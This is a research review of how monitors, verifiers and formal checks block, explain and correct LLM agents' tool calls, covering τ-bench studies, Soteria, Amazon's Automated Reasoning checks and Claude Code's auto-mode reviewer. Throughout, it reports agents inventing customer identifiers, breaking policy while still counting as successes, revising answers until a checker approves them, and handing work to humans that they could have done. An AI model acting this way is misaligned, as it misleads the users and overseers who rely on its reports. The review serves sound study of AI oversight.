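When a monitor blocks a cancellation, the customer's request is still open. The agent might find a permitted way to help, or explain why it has to refuse. It might also give up on a request it could have fulfilled, or try another action that breaks a different rule. The number of blocked actions doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so the safe success rate is a better measure.

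*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ-bench episode that went well after a verifier blocked the agent, though most blocked agents in that experiment did worse. A customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The record showed an uninsured basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours before. The agent tried to refund it anyway, and the verifier rejected the action. The agent then explained the policy, trusted the record over the customer's repeated claim, and transferred the case to a human, which the benchmark scored as a success.

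### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues compared three designs on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and then, under a separate prompt, checked the proposed action before it ran. The checking prompt included the domain's safety rules in one design and only general guidance in the other. They ran each task three times per design with each of two small open-weight models, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

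The "verifier" was the agent's own model with a different prompt, which makes it closer to self-critique than to a formal monitor. It could reject a proposal and send it back for revision, but after three rejections in one turn the software ran the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, so it had little effect on the results.

| Tasks completed → completed with no violation (%) | No verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
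|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 0.0 | 23.3 → 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 → 0.0 | 21.5 → 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 0.7 | 25.3 → 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 → 2.6 | 5.5 → 2.9 |

The safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and design. It was at least as low without a verifier, so the verifier failed to fix the problem but did not cause it. The "tax" in the paper's title is mainly extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, which the simplest design did not have.

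Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, with the exact figure of 94.1% coming from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. They describe this as a share of episodes in their introduction and conclusion, but in their results section they define it as the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant tool call each time one is proposed, which makes it a share of actions.

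That figure is hard to reconcile with their audit, in which 93.7% of the same model's retail episodes across the three designs contained made-up or unsupported identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the tool accepted it. The verifier would probably have allowed this call too, because it was prompted to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity. The two percentages probably cover different violations.

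The audit may also have been too strict. It defined violations to include any use of an identifier that did not come from retrieved records. Taken literally, that covers a user ID that the customer typed into the chat, as happened in the refund episode. Sah and colleagues present that episode as a safe recovery, yet they report a safe success rate of 0.0% for the same model, domain and design. Either the episode came from a different set of runs or the audit found a violation in it.

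### How often agents recovered

Sah and colleagues define recovery as completing the task after at least one intervention, whether or not the agent broke a rule. They report recovery rates ranging from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks to nearly zero on the retail tasks. GPT-OSS-20B's retail figure is based on only three safety rejections, none of which led to a completed task. The same model's retail rate was 17.4% for what they call policy recovery, a separate category.

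Agents completed a slightly smaller share of episodes when the verifier rejected actions but no tool errors occurred. Across the designs with a verifier, they completed 18.7% of these episodes, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither rejections nor tool errors. The rate was 7.7% in episodes with both rejections and tool errors, such as badly formed calls. Harder tasks probably cause more of both, so these differences don't show how much the rejections themselves affected completion.

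Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents that invent credentials once the verifier blocks their first route. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the agents also invented credentials when there was no verifier. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it.

They also suggest, but do not test, that blocking could make an agent's behaviour worse because refusals may be rare in training. A blocked agent would then be in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another mistake. An agent that errs at a rate of ε per step should make about Tε mistakes in T steps, but the total can grow in proportion to T²ε if each mistake leads to more unfamiliar situations. The experiment shows little sign of mistakes compounding this way within a turn, since more than 95% of the runs of consecutive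 rejections contained only one rejection. The agents usually got past the verifier on the next attempt and failed the task later.

### Better checks and better explanations

A formal check had a much larger effect with another weak model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) put four short programs between GPT-4o-mini and the database in τ²-bench's airline tasks. Each program compared a proposed change with the current records and gave a reason if it rejected the change. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger set of new runs showed almost the same gain. The prompted verifier that Sah and colleagues tested had raised GPT-OSS-20B's airline completions by only 0.6 points.

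Blocking can raise the success rate by itself because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. If the agent should have refused a cancellation, blocking it leaves the database correct, even if the agent does nothing useful afterwards. If the agent should have made a different change, it still has to work out which change to make. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so the agent still failed about two thirds of the time.

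The gain depended heavily on the quality of each check. Nearly all of it came from one that tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, and that check was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little on the retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to tell an agent why its action was blocked. The monitor, written in Lean, either reported only that the call had not run, or also gave the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Five Qwen models recovered 48 blocked actions with the explanation and 34 without it.

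| Average of five Qwen models on τ²-bench | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 72.7 |
| Monitor, bare denial | 68.9 |
| Monitor, denial with rule and hint | 70.9 |

The explanation helped four of the five models, but the largest completed fewer tasks with it (71.2%) than with a bare denial (75.9%). Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

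Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a correction without the model's help. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can return 40, along with a proof that the policy permits it. The search found a permitted correction for 88 of 252 recorded calls that the monitor had blocked because of a wrong value, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. It isn't yet part of the running system, and someone must define which changes would still give the user what they asked for.

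In *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), the monitor tells the agent which step is missing, such as checking the balance before transferring money. It sent back 292 actions, and in 198 cases (68%) the agent produced an acceptable one within three attempts. The rate was 95% for software development tasks but only 51% for smart-home and robot tasks, where the agent had to reason about the state of physical devices. With the monitor, the share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3. Batole and colleagues state that the agents with and without the monitor both used GPT-4o-mini, but their description of the implementation names the stronger o1, so a better model may explain part of the gain.

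The benefit of guidance also depends on the model. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compared blocking alone with blocking plus trusted advice on how to recover. The advice substantially helped some models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed almost every task with blocking alone, which left little room for improvement.

Recovery is harder if the system is already in an unsafe state, because every next step may still leave some limit exceeded. A monitor that accepts only fully safe results would then block repairs too. *SiLR* (2026) addresses this by simulating each proposed action and adding a third verdict, "safe progress", between pass and fail. It keeps the safety measures separate because a combined score could improve while one of them got worse.

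### Verifying the plan first

These systems all intervene only after the agent proposes something forbidden. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model instead writes a plan, which is verified before the agent calls any tool. This requires two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy formula restricts the sequence of calls, as the cancellation rule in the previous section did.

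The plan is a guarded transition system, which is essentially a flowchart that software can check. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards determine which step comes next. He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation, which in simplified form is:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)             then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)  then CHECK_RULES
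CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     then DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        then NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)         then DONE
```

The policy in this example allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger has flown none of the trip. The plan never checks this. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and tries to prove three things:

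1. **Contracts:** every call meets its tool's requirements, given what the earlier calls guarantee.
2. **Progress:** the plan cannot get stuck. At `CHECK_RULES`, for instance, the booking is either at most 24 hours old or older, so one branch is always available.
3. **Policy:** every possible path through the plan obeys every formula.

The faulty plan fails the policy check. To run this check, Soteria adds a log for each relevant tool to the Dafny version of the plan. The formula for flown flights then becomes a statement about two logs. For every entry i in the log of cancellations, there must be an entry j in the log of flown-flight checks such that

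step(j) < step(i), reservation(j) = reservation(i) and result(j) = true

On the path that ends in `DONE`, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-flight checks has none. No suitable j exists, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria passes the error to the planning model, which can add the missing check and try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

Long plans are harder to get right, so the planner can also assemble them from smaller plans that Soteria has already verified, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the planner could use these sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

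The agent then works through the task with a flowchart of the remaining steps in its prompt. The agent can depart from this plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the contracts and formulas. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to run that check first. The flowchart shows the steps that follow the check, which an ordinary error message does not.

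Planning also helps with rules that require a later action, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking. If the agent must read back every file it writes, Dafny can reject any plan that might end with a file not read back. An agent that ignores the plan can still skip this step, and the monitor detects that only at the end.

### Whether safety costs completed tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and a command line. No run with Soteria broke any of the formulas. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had these results:

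| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no guardrail (%) | 64.0 | 53.5 | 30.2 |
| Completed with no violation, no guardrail (%) | 52.0 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| Completed with no violation, best baseline (%) | 56.0 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| Completed with no violation, Soteria (%) | 88.0 | 90.4 | 18.6 |
| Cost per task, no guardrail | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

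(The best baseline was AgentSpec on the airline tasks and the unguarded agent on the other two sets.)

He et al. conclude that a system need not trade off safety against utility. The airline and retail results support this if a higher cost is acceptable. Soteria costs more in those tests because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

Toolathlon is a counterexample. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed eight, all without a violation. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. One rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, so failing to reread a correct file counts as a violation. A user who only wanted the right file would have been better off without Soteria. With Soteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number,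 and Gemini 3 Flash completed one more.

The trade-off can be much larger if the agent lacks permission to do its job, because advice about recovery can't help with a task that requires a forbidden change. In another test by Sankar and colleagues, their monitor let agents read certain records but not change anything. The success rate of direct hijacking attempts fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

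Soteria's perfect record is also less informative than it looks, because the same formulas guided the planner, controlled the monitor and scored every system. A run with Soteria could therefore hardly break them, and its score doesn't measure compliance with rules that have no formula. He et al. used 24 airline, 33 retail and 41 Toolathlon formulas, which they drafted with a model and validated by hand. They corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

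Some of the formulas are also looser than the airline's policy. The cancellation formula allows any insured ticket to be cancelled for any reason, so the monitor would approve a cancellation due to a change of plans, which the airline should refuse. None of the 24 airline formulas requires the customer's explicit confirmation, but Sah and colleagues did check for it. The safe success rates in the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though the tasks are similar.

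Other audits show how much the choice of rules matters. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral on τ-bench and found that 27–78% of apparent successes involved a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

### What made Soteria's agents succeed

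Soteria's largest gain came mainly from getting the agent to act. On the retail tasks, it raised the Opus agent's score by almost 44 points, though violations had lowered the unguarded agent's score by only seven. The unguarded agent made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and transferred 23 customers to a human. In one case it made 11 calls to look up the customer, order and products for an exchange, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, the agent had a plan that specified which change to make and when.

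On the airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time with two weaker models.

| Airline tasks completed with no violation (%) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan or monitor | 34 | 28 |
| Unverified plan | 44 | 32 |
| Plan verified with Dafny | 46 | 32 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50 | 38 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans, plus monitor | 60 | 62 |

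Verification by itself added two points for one model and none for the other. The monitor added 24 points for Gemini 3 Flash, more than any other part, and ten for GPT-5.4-mini, the same as the unverified plan. But He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan, so it is unclear whether the agents needed the plan to recover from a block or could have recovered using only the monitor's error messages.

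AgentSpec comes closest to that missing comparison because it is a rule monitor without a plan. In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, it averaged 48.0% on the airline tasks and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs, which may have lowered its score. AgentSpec also let some violations through, so it isn't equivalent to Soteria's monitor. He and colleagues did not compare Soteria with Agent-C, which has the model replace each rejected call.

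The contrast between Soteria and the Verifier Tax experiment could come from the type of verifier, the strength of the model or the guidance from the plan. The results from Reddy and colleagues suggest the verifier matters, since their formal checks helped a weak model that had no plan. To separate the three explanations, researchers could give a weak and a strong model the same tasks, with either a formal monitor or a prompted one, and with or without a verified plan. They would need to score every run against rules that neither the planner nor the monitor had used.

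If the type of verifier matters most, the formal monitor should beat the prompted one even with the weak model and no plan. If model strength matters most, the strong model should recover well from either monitor's rejections. Showing some agents the plan only after a block would most clearly reveal its effect on recovery. If those agents did no better than agents given only an error message, the plan would be useful for guiding ordinary work rather than recovery, as it seems to have been on the retail tasks.

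## Turning written rules into formulas a machine can check

Before a monitor can enforce an airline's policy, someone has to turn the policy into formulas. Experts wrote or checked the formulas in several of the systems above, including Soteria, but language models can now do much of the translation.

A solver cannot detect a translation error, because it has only the formulas to work from. Soteria's cancellation formula left out the requirement that the insurance cover the customer's reason, so a solver could correctly prove from it that an insured customer whose plans have changed may cancel. The facts of the case need translating too, and if the software records a change of plans as a health problem, the cancellation will be approved even if the formula is right.

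### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

An and colleagues describe Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services product. It translates a company's policy once, before the chatbot goes into service, and then translates each answer as the chatbot produces it.

The software splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The park's low-season price becomes "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". If a rule is malformed, the language model receives the error and repairs it. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so the software merges variables whose written descriptions are close in meaning. The result is a policy model, which an expert can inspect, test and correct.

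When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (what the answer claims). Two translations can look different and mean the same thing, so a solver compares what they imply. The confidence in a pair of premises and conclusion is

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that imply "if P, then C" and do not contradict P) / (number of translations)

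The formula excludes translations that contradict P because a false premise implies anything. If two models translate the answer as "may not enter" and one as "may enter", the first reading gets a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, the system requires all three translations to agree.

The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy model. It looks for a scenario that fits the policy and the premises but makes the conclusion false. If none exists, the conclusion must follow. It also looks for a scenario that makes the conclusion true. The system returns the first finding in this list that applies:

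| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The policy model has no variables for what the text is about |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | The policy and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The policy and premises imply that the conclusion is true |
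| Satisfiable | The conclusion is true in some scenarios and false in others |

The system has to test for "impossible" before "valid" because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

### The park ticket, to the cent

In the park example, the chatbot told a senior that $35.40 was not enough for a visit in low season. The solver's two scenarios work out as follows:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
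|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee (75% of $50) | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount (40%, or 25% if the visitor uses credits) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the $10 discount processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Amount covered by credits | $0 | $15.00 |
| Cost of those credits, at $0.60 each | $0 | $9.00 |
| Remainder paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
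| Total after 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Credits come in packs of five and can cover at most half of the fee. Ten credits would bring the total to $37.54, and 20 would exceed the limit, so the visitor can get in only by using exactly 15. Because 15 works, the result is "satisfiable".

An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer, and both approved it. They dismissed credits because credits reduce the senior discount, but neither model calculated the total with credits.

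The finding also depends on how the system translated one phrase. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", which the policy model encodes as the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the phrase meant the $38.125 fee, the tax would be $3.81, the total would be $35.94, and the correct finding would be "valid". The visitor could not afford the ticket under either reading. The solver's arithmetic would be correct under both, but only the park knows which one it intended.

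### Fewer wrong approvals, and far fewer right ones

An and colleagues tested the system on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. The answers are valid in 377 of the pairs. They created most of the others by altering valid answers, for example by deleting a necessary condition or reversing the claim. Each checker judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. No expert had corrected the policy models.

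| Checker | Right approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | "Soundness" (%) | Recall (%) | Credibility of an approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 14.9 | 94.4 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2 | 16.9 | 93.2 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 28.0 | 92.2 |
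| Three model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2 | 32.4 | 92.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 55.0 | 92.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several sampled answers) | 976 | 118 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| LINC (an earlier system that uses logic) | 75 | 1 | 99.9 | 6.6 | 98.7 |

Recall is the share of valid answers that the checker approved. At its strictest setting, Amazon's system approved 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or about 15%. LINC approved even fewer, partly because it could not translate the text in 696 cases.

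"Soundness" here depends on the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker can score well by approving very little, as An and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Someone reading an approved answer cares more about how likely that approval is to be wrong, and at the strictest setting about 1 approval in 18 was.

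By that measure, the formal system has only a small lead. About 1 in 14 of Sonnet 4.5's approvals were wrong, and it approved nearly four times as many valid answers. With a single translation, Amazon's system performed about as well as the panel of three model judges, so using logic did not by itself make approvals more credible on this test. But the strictest setting let through far fewer wrong answers than Sonnet (10 instead of 49), which might matter most to a company liable for its chatbot's promises. Sonnet 4.5 is several generations old, so a current model might do better, both as a judge and as a translator.

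Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed 148 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong approval does at least nine times as much harm as withholding a right one. Withholding a right one can do little harm, since the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the customer to a person. The extra translations also add time, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

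Comparing the translations reveals only mistakes on which the translators differ. If all three misread an answer in the same way, the system reports full confidence. The comparison also can't reveal a wrong rule in the policy model, because all three translations are tested against the same rules.

### Revising an answer until it passes

When the system returns a finding other than "valid", it includes an explanation that the chatbot can use to revise its answer. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the policy models. The share of answers the system found valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds of revision.

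| First finding | Found valid within five rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8 |
| No translations | 40.0 |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6 |
| Impossible | 0 |

An answer labeled "satisfiable" is often missing a condition, and comparing the two scenarios shows what it is. The park's chatbot could change its answer to "No, unless you pay partly with credits". Rewriting the answer helps much less when the policy model lacks a variable or has two that overlap, because then the policy model itself needs fixing.

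These percentages count the system's own approvals, and a chatbot that keeps revising until a checker approves may produce an answer that satisfies the checker without being correct. A second experiment, which allowed up to ten rounds of revision on ConditionalQA-logic, gives some idea of this risk. The questions included 14 that the source documents do not answer. Amazon's system approved a final answer to one of the 14, and a panel of three model judges approved nine. Three other model-based checkers approved all 14, and by the end they were approving more than 99% of answers overall. Amazon's system has low recall, so it fails to approve many correct answers, but the same strictness kept it from approving answers to the other 13 questions.

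### Planning problems, then and now

Language models can also translate a request into a problem for a conventional planner. In PDDL, a domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could write the problem file from a description in ordinary language. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

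A planning file can easily be solvable but wrong. If the user wants block A on block B and the file has B on A, the planner will find a plan and a plan validator will accept it, since both work from the file. Checking the file itself is harder, because two correct files can look different. With only three blocks, the goal "A on B and B on C" already implies that C is on the table and nothing is on A, so it doesn't matter whether the file lists those facts. The Planetarium software fills in the implied facts, turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether renaming the objects makes its graph match a reference file's graph. It can do this for only three planning domains.

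Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a range of 24.8% to 34.2% from this line of work. Those figures no longer describe the strongest models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two attempts to repair each file.

| Files that described the right problem (%) | First attempt | After repairs |
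|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 100 |

The repair loop used a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language model that compared the file with the description. With GPT-4.1-mini, these checks together accepted half of the files, although only 26.7% were correct. Even if every correct file was accepted, nearly half of the accepted files were wrong. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand and agreed with the language model's verdict on only 13, because the model had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

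The results are much less clear for problems involving durations and quantities. The checks accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files, but only 6.7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. A correct file can fail to match because the comparison does not recognise every equivalent way of writing a problem. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere in a wide range.

The Planetarium descriptions are also tidier than most people's requests, and the models received a correct domain file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video game testers had written informally. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from things the domain model could not express. A better translator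 cannot fix these unless it can ask what the tester meant or extend the domain.

### Translating requests and reasoning

Some systems translate material other than a company's policy. FormalJudge translates a user's request and the record of what an agent did, VeriCoT translates a model's written reasoning, and VeriSafe Agent (VSA) translates instructions to an agent that operates a phone.

| System | What it translates | What the formal check tests |
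|---|---|---|
| FormalJudge | The request, and facts from the agent's record | Whether the finished run met the request |
| VeriCoT | Each reasoning step and the premises behind it | Whether each step follows from earlier steps and the premises |
| VSA | The user's instruction | Whether the next action fits the instruction |

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, give the example of a user who wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A language model extracts these facts and writes the requirements in Dafny:

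450 + 300 ≤ 800 (true)

check-in date ≥ arrival date (false, since 15 March is before 16 March)

FormalJudge correctly rejects the run, but the second formula mistranslates the user's request. The user asked to check in on the arrival day, and the formula would also accept a hotel stay that started two days later. This error appears in the published example, which suggests how easily readers miss such mistakes.

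On GPT-4o's runs in a safety benchmark, FormalJudge scored 77.3%, compared with 58.0% for a plain model judge and 68.7% for a judge that could write and run Python checks. A vote of three frontier models determined the correct verdicts, and one of the three also powered all of these judges, so the scores measure agreement with those models. Formal proof probably doesn't explain the advantage over Python, which can check whether 750 is at most 800 just as reliably. Breaking the request into small questions may explain more of it. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model's mistakes in breaking up the request or extracting the facts.

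VeriCoT has to handle reasoning that leaves premises unstated. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model reasoning that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from the birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A solver then confirms the step. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, 45.2% of the reasoning passed with such added premises, compared with only 3.3% without them.

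| VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Logic puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Correct answers among those that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning that passed after feedback | 60.1 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Correct answers overall after feedback | 74.1 | 82.0 | 81.4 |

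A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles, but it adds little on the biomedical questions. The feedback mostly made the reasoning easier to verify and hardly changed how many answers were correct. Feng and colleagues point out that VeriCoT proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. Either translation can be wrong, and a premise can be false. An optional language model check screens the premises, so the verdict may depend partly on another model's output.

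VSA translates the instruction once and then checks the agent's actions against it without another call to a language model. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, use the instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m., or do nothing if it is unavailable. The main rule becomes:

name = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available → reserve

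The user never mentioned today, and although that date is a sensible guess, it would make the monitor block a reservation for tomorrow. To catch translation mistakes, a second language model turns the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the instruction. This should expose an added date, though the third model could miss it by making the same guess.

VSA gave the right verdict in 94.3% of 300 test cases, half of which contained a deliberate mismatch between the instruction and the actions. On the 50 most complex cases, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o reviewing each action before it ran. On 25 complex tasks, the phone agent completed 10 by itself and 19 with VSA's feedback, while GPT-4o's feedback didn't help it complete any of the tasks it had failed.

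Even VSA's check is not entirely formal. VSA treats two pieces of text as equal if their similarity in meaning is above a fixed threshold, because an app might write "January 1st" where the user wrote "Jan 01". It could therefore treat two restaurants with similar names as the same one.

### The work left for experts

In VSA, app developers have to supply the vocabulary that the translating model uses. They define each relevant state, such as the details of a reservation, and specify when it changes. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 lines of code per state. They had no access to the source code of the apps in their tests, so they annotated the screens by hand. Developers also have to decide how much detail to include, because too much leads to false rejects and too little lets wrong actions through.

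Amazon's system writes its own vocabulary, so the expert has to find its mistakes. A linter, a program that looks for common faults, lists unused variables and contradictory rules. The expert can read the rules in logic or in English sentences built from fixed templates instead of by a language model, which might misdescribe the rules. The expert can also write test questions with known answers. The solver can generate scenarios with the outcomes that the policy model implies, and the expert decides whether the policy is meant to produce those outcomes.

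An and colleagues tried this process on Ryanair's refund policy. It begins with a general rule that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The first translation contained both of these rules:

flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel → no refund

passenger denied boarding → refund

A passenger the airline turned away at the gate meets both conditions, so the rules contradict each other. The system returned "impossible" and listed the two rules, so the expert knew to add the exception to the first one.

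Other problems were gaps in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who waits and then travels still qualifies. It also leaves unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. A language model can pick an interpretation, but someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether it is the right one. (Rules that nobody has written down are a separate problem, because there is no text to translate.)

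| Ryanair policy, 62 test statements | Before expert corrections | After expert corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Wrong statements approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The corrections took several person-hours. They nearly doubled the recall, from 25% to 45.5%, without the loss of soundness that usually comes with more approvals. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because only about a third of the test statements were new to the people making the corrections. Also, 18 wrong statements are too few to show that wrong approvals have become rare.

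The company can reuse a corrected policy model for every later answer, but long documents need far more review. When An and colleagues ran the translation on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. At one minute per rule, an expert would need more than 24 hours to read them all once, without considering how they interact.

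## Replacing human approval with a reviewing model

Someone can turn an airline's written policy into rules, but a coding agent can run almost any command on a developer's computer, and few developers have listed the ones they would allow. Coding tools therefore began by asking the developer to approve each risky action. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a reviewing model answer instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's current documentation page, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

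### What people catch when they approve each action

In Anthropic's first report on auto mode, from March 2026, Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, they approved 97%. They rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code showed them a whole plan instead of a single action. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

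The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of how carefully people review. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A user may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode's reviewing model judged the same commands.

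| Dangerous commands | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewing model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the model caught 89.0%. Having a tester check whatever the model allowed would have caught only six more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the model's verdicts, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed. The commands the model missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise too, although six is a small number to reason from.

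The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains this decline, but not why the testers' rate was so low to begin with.

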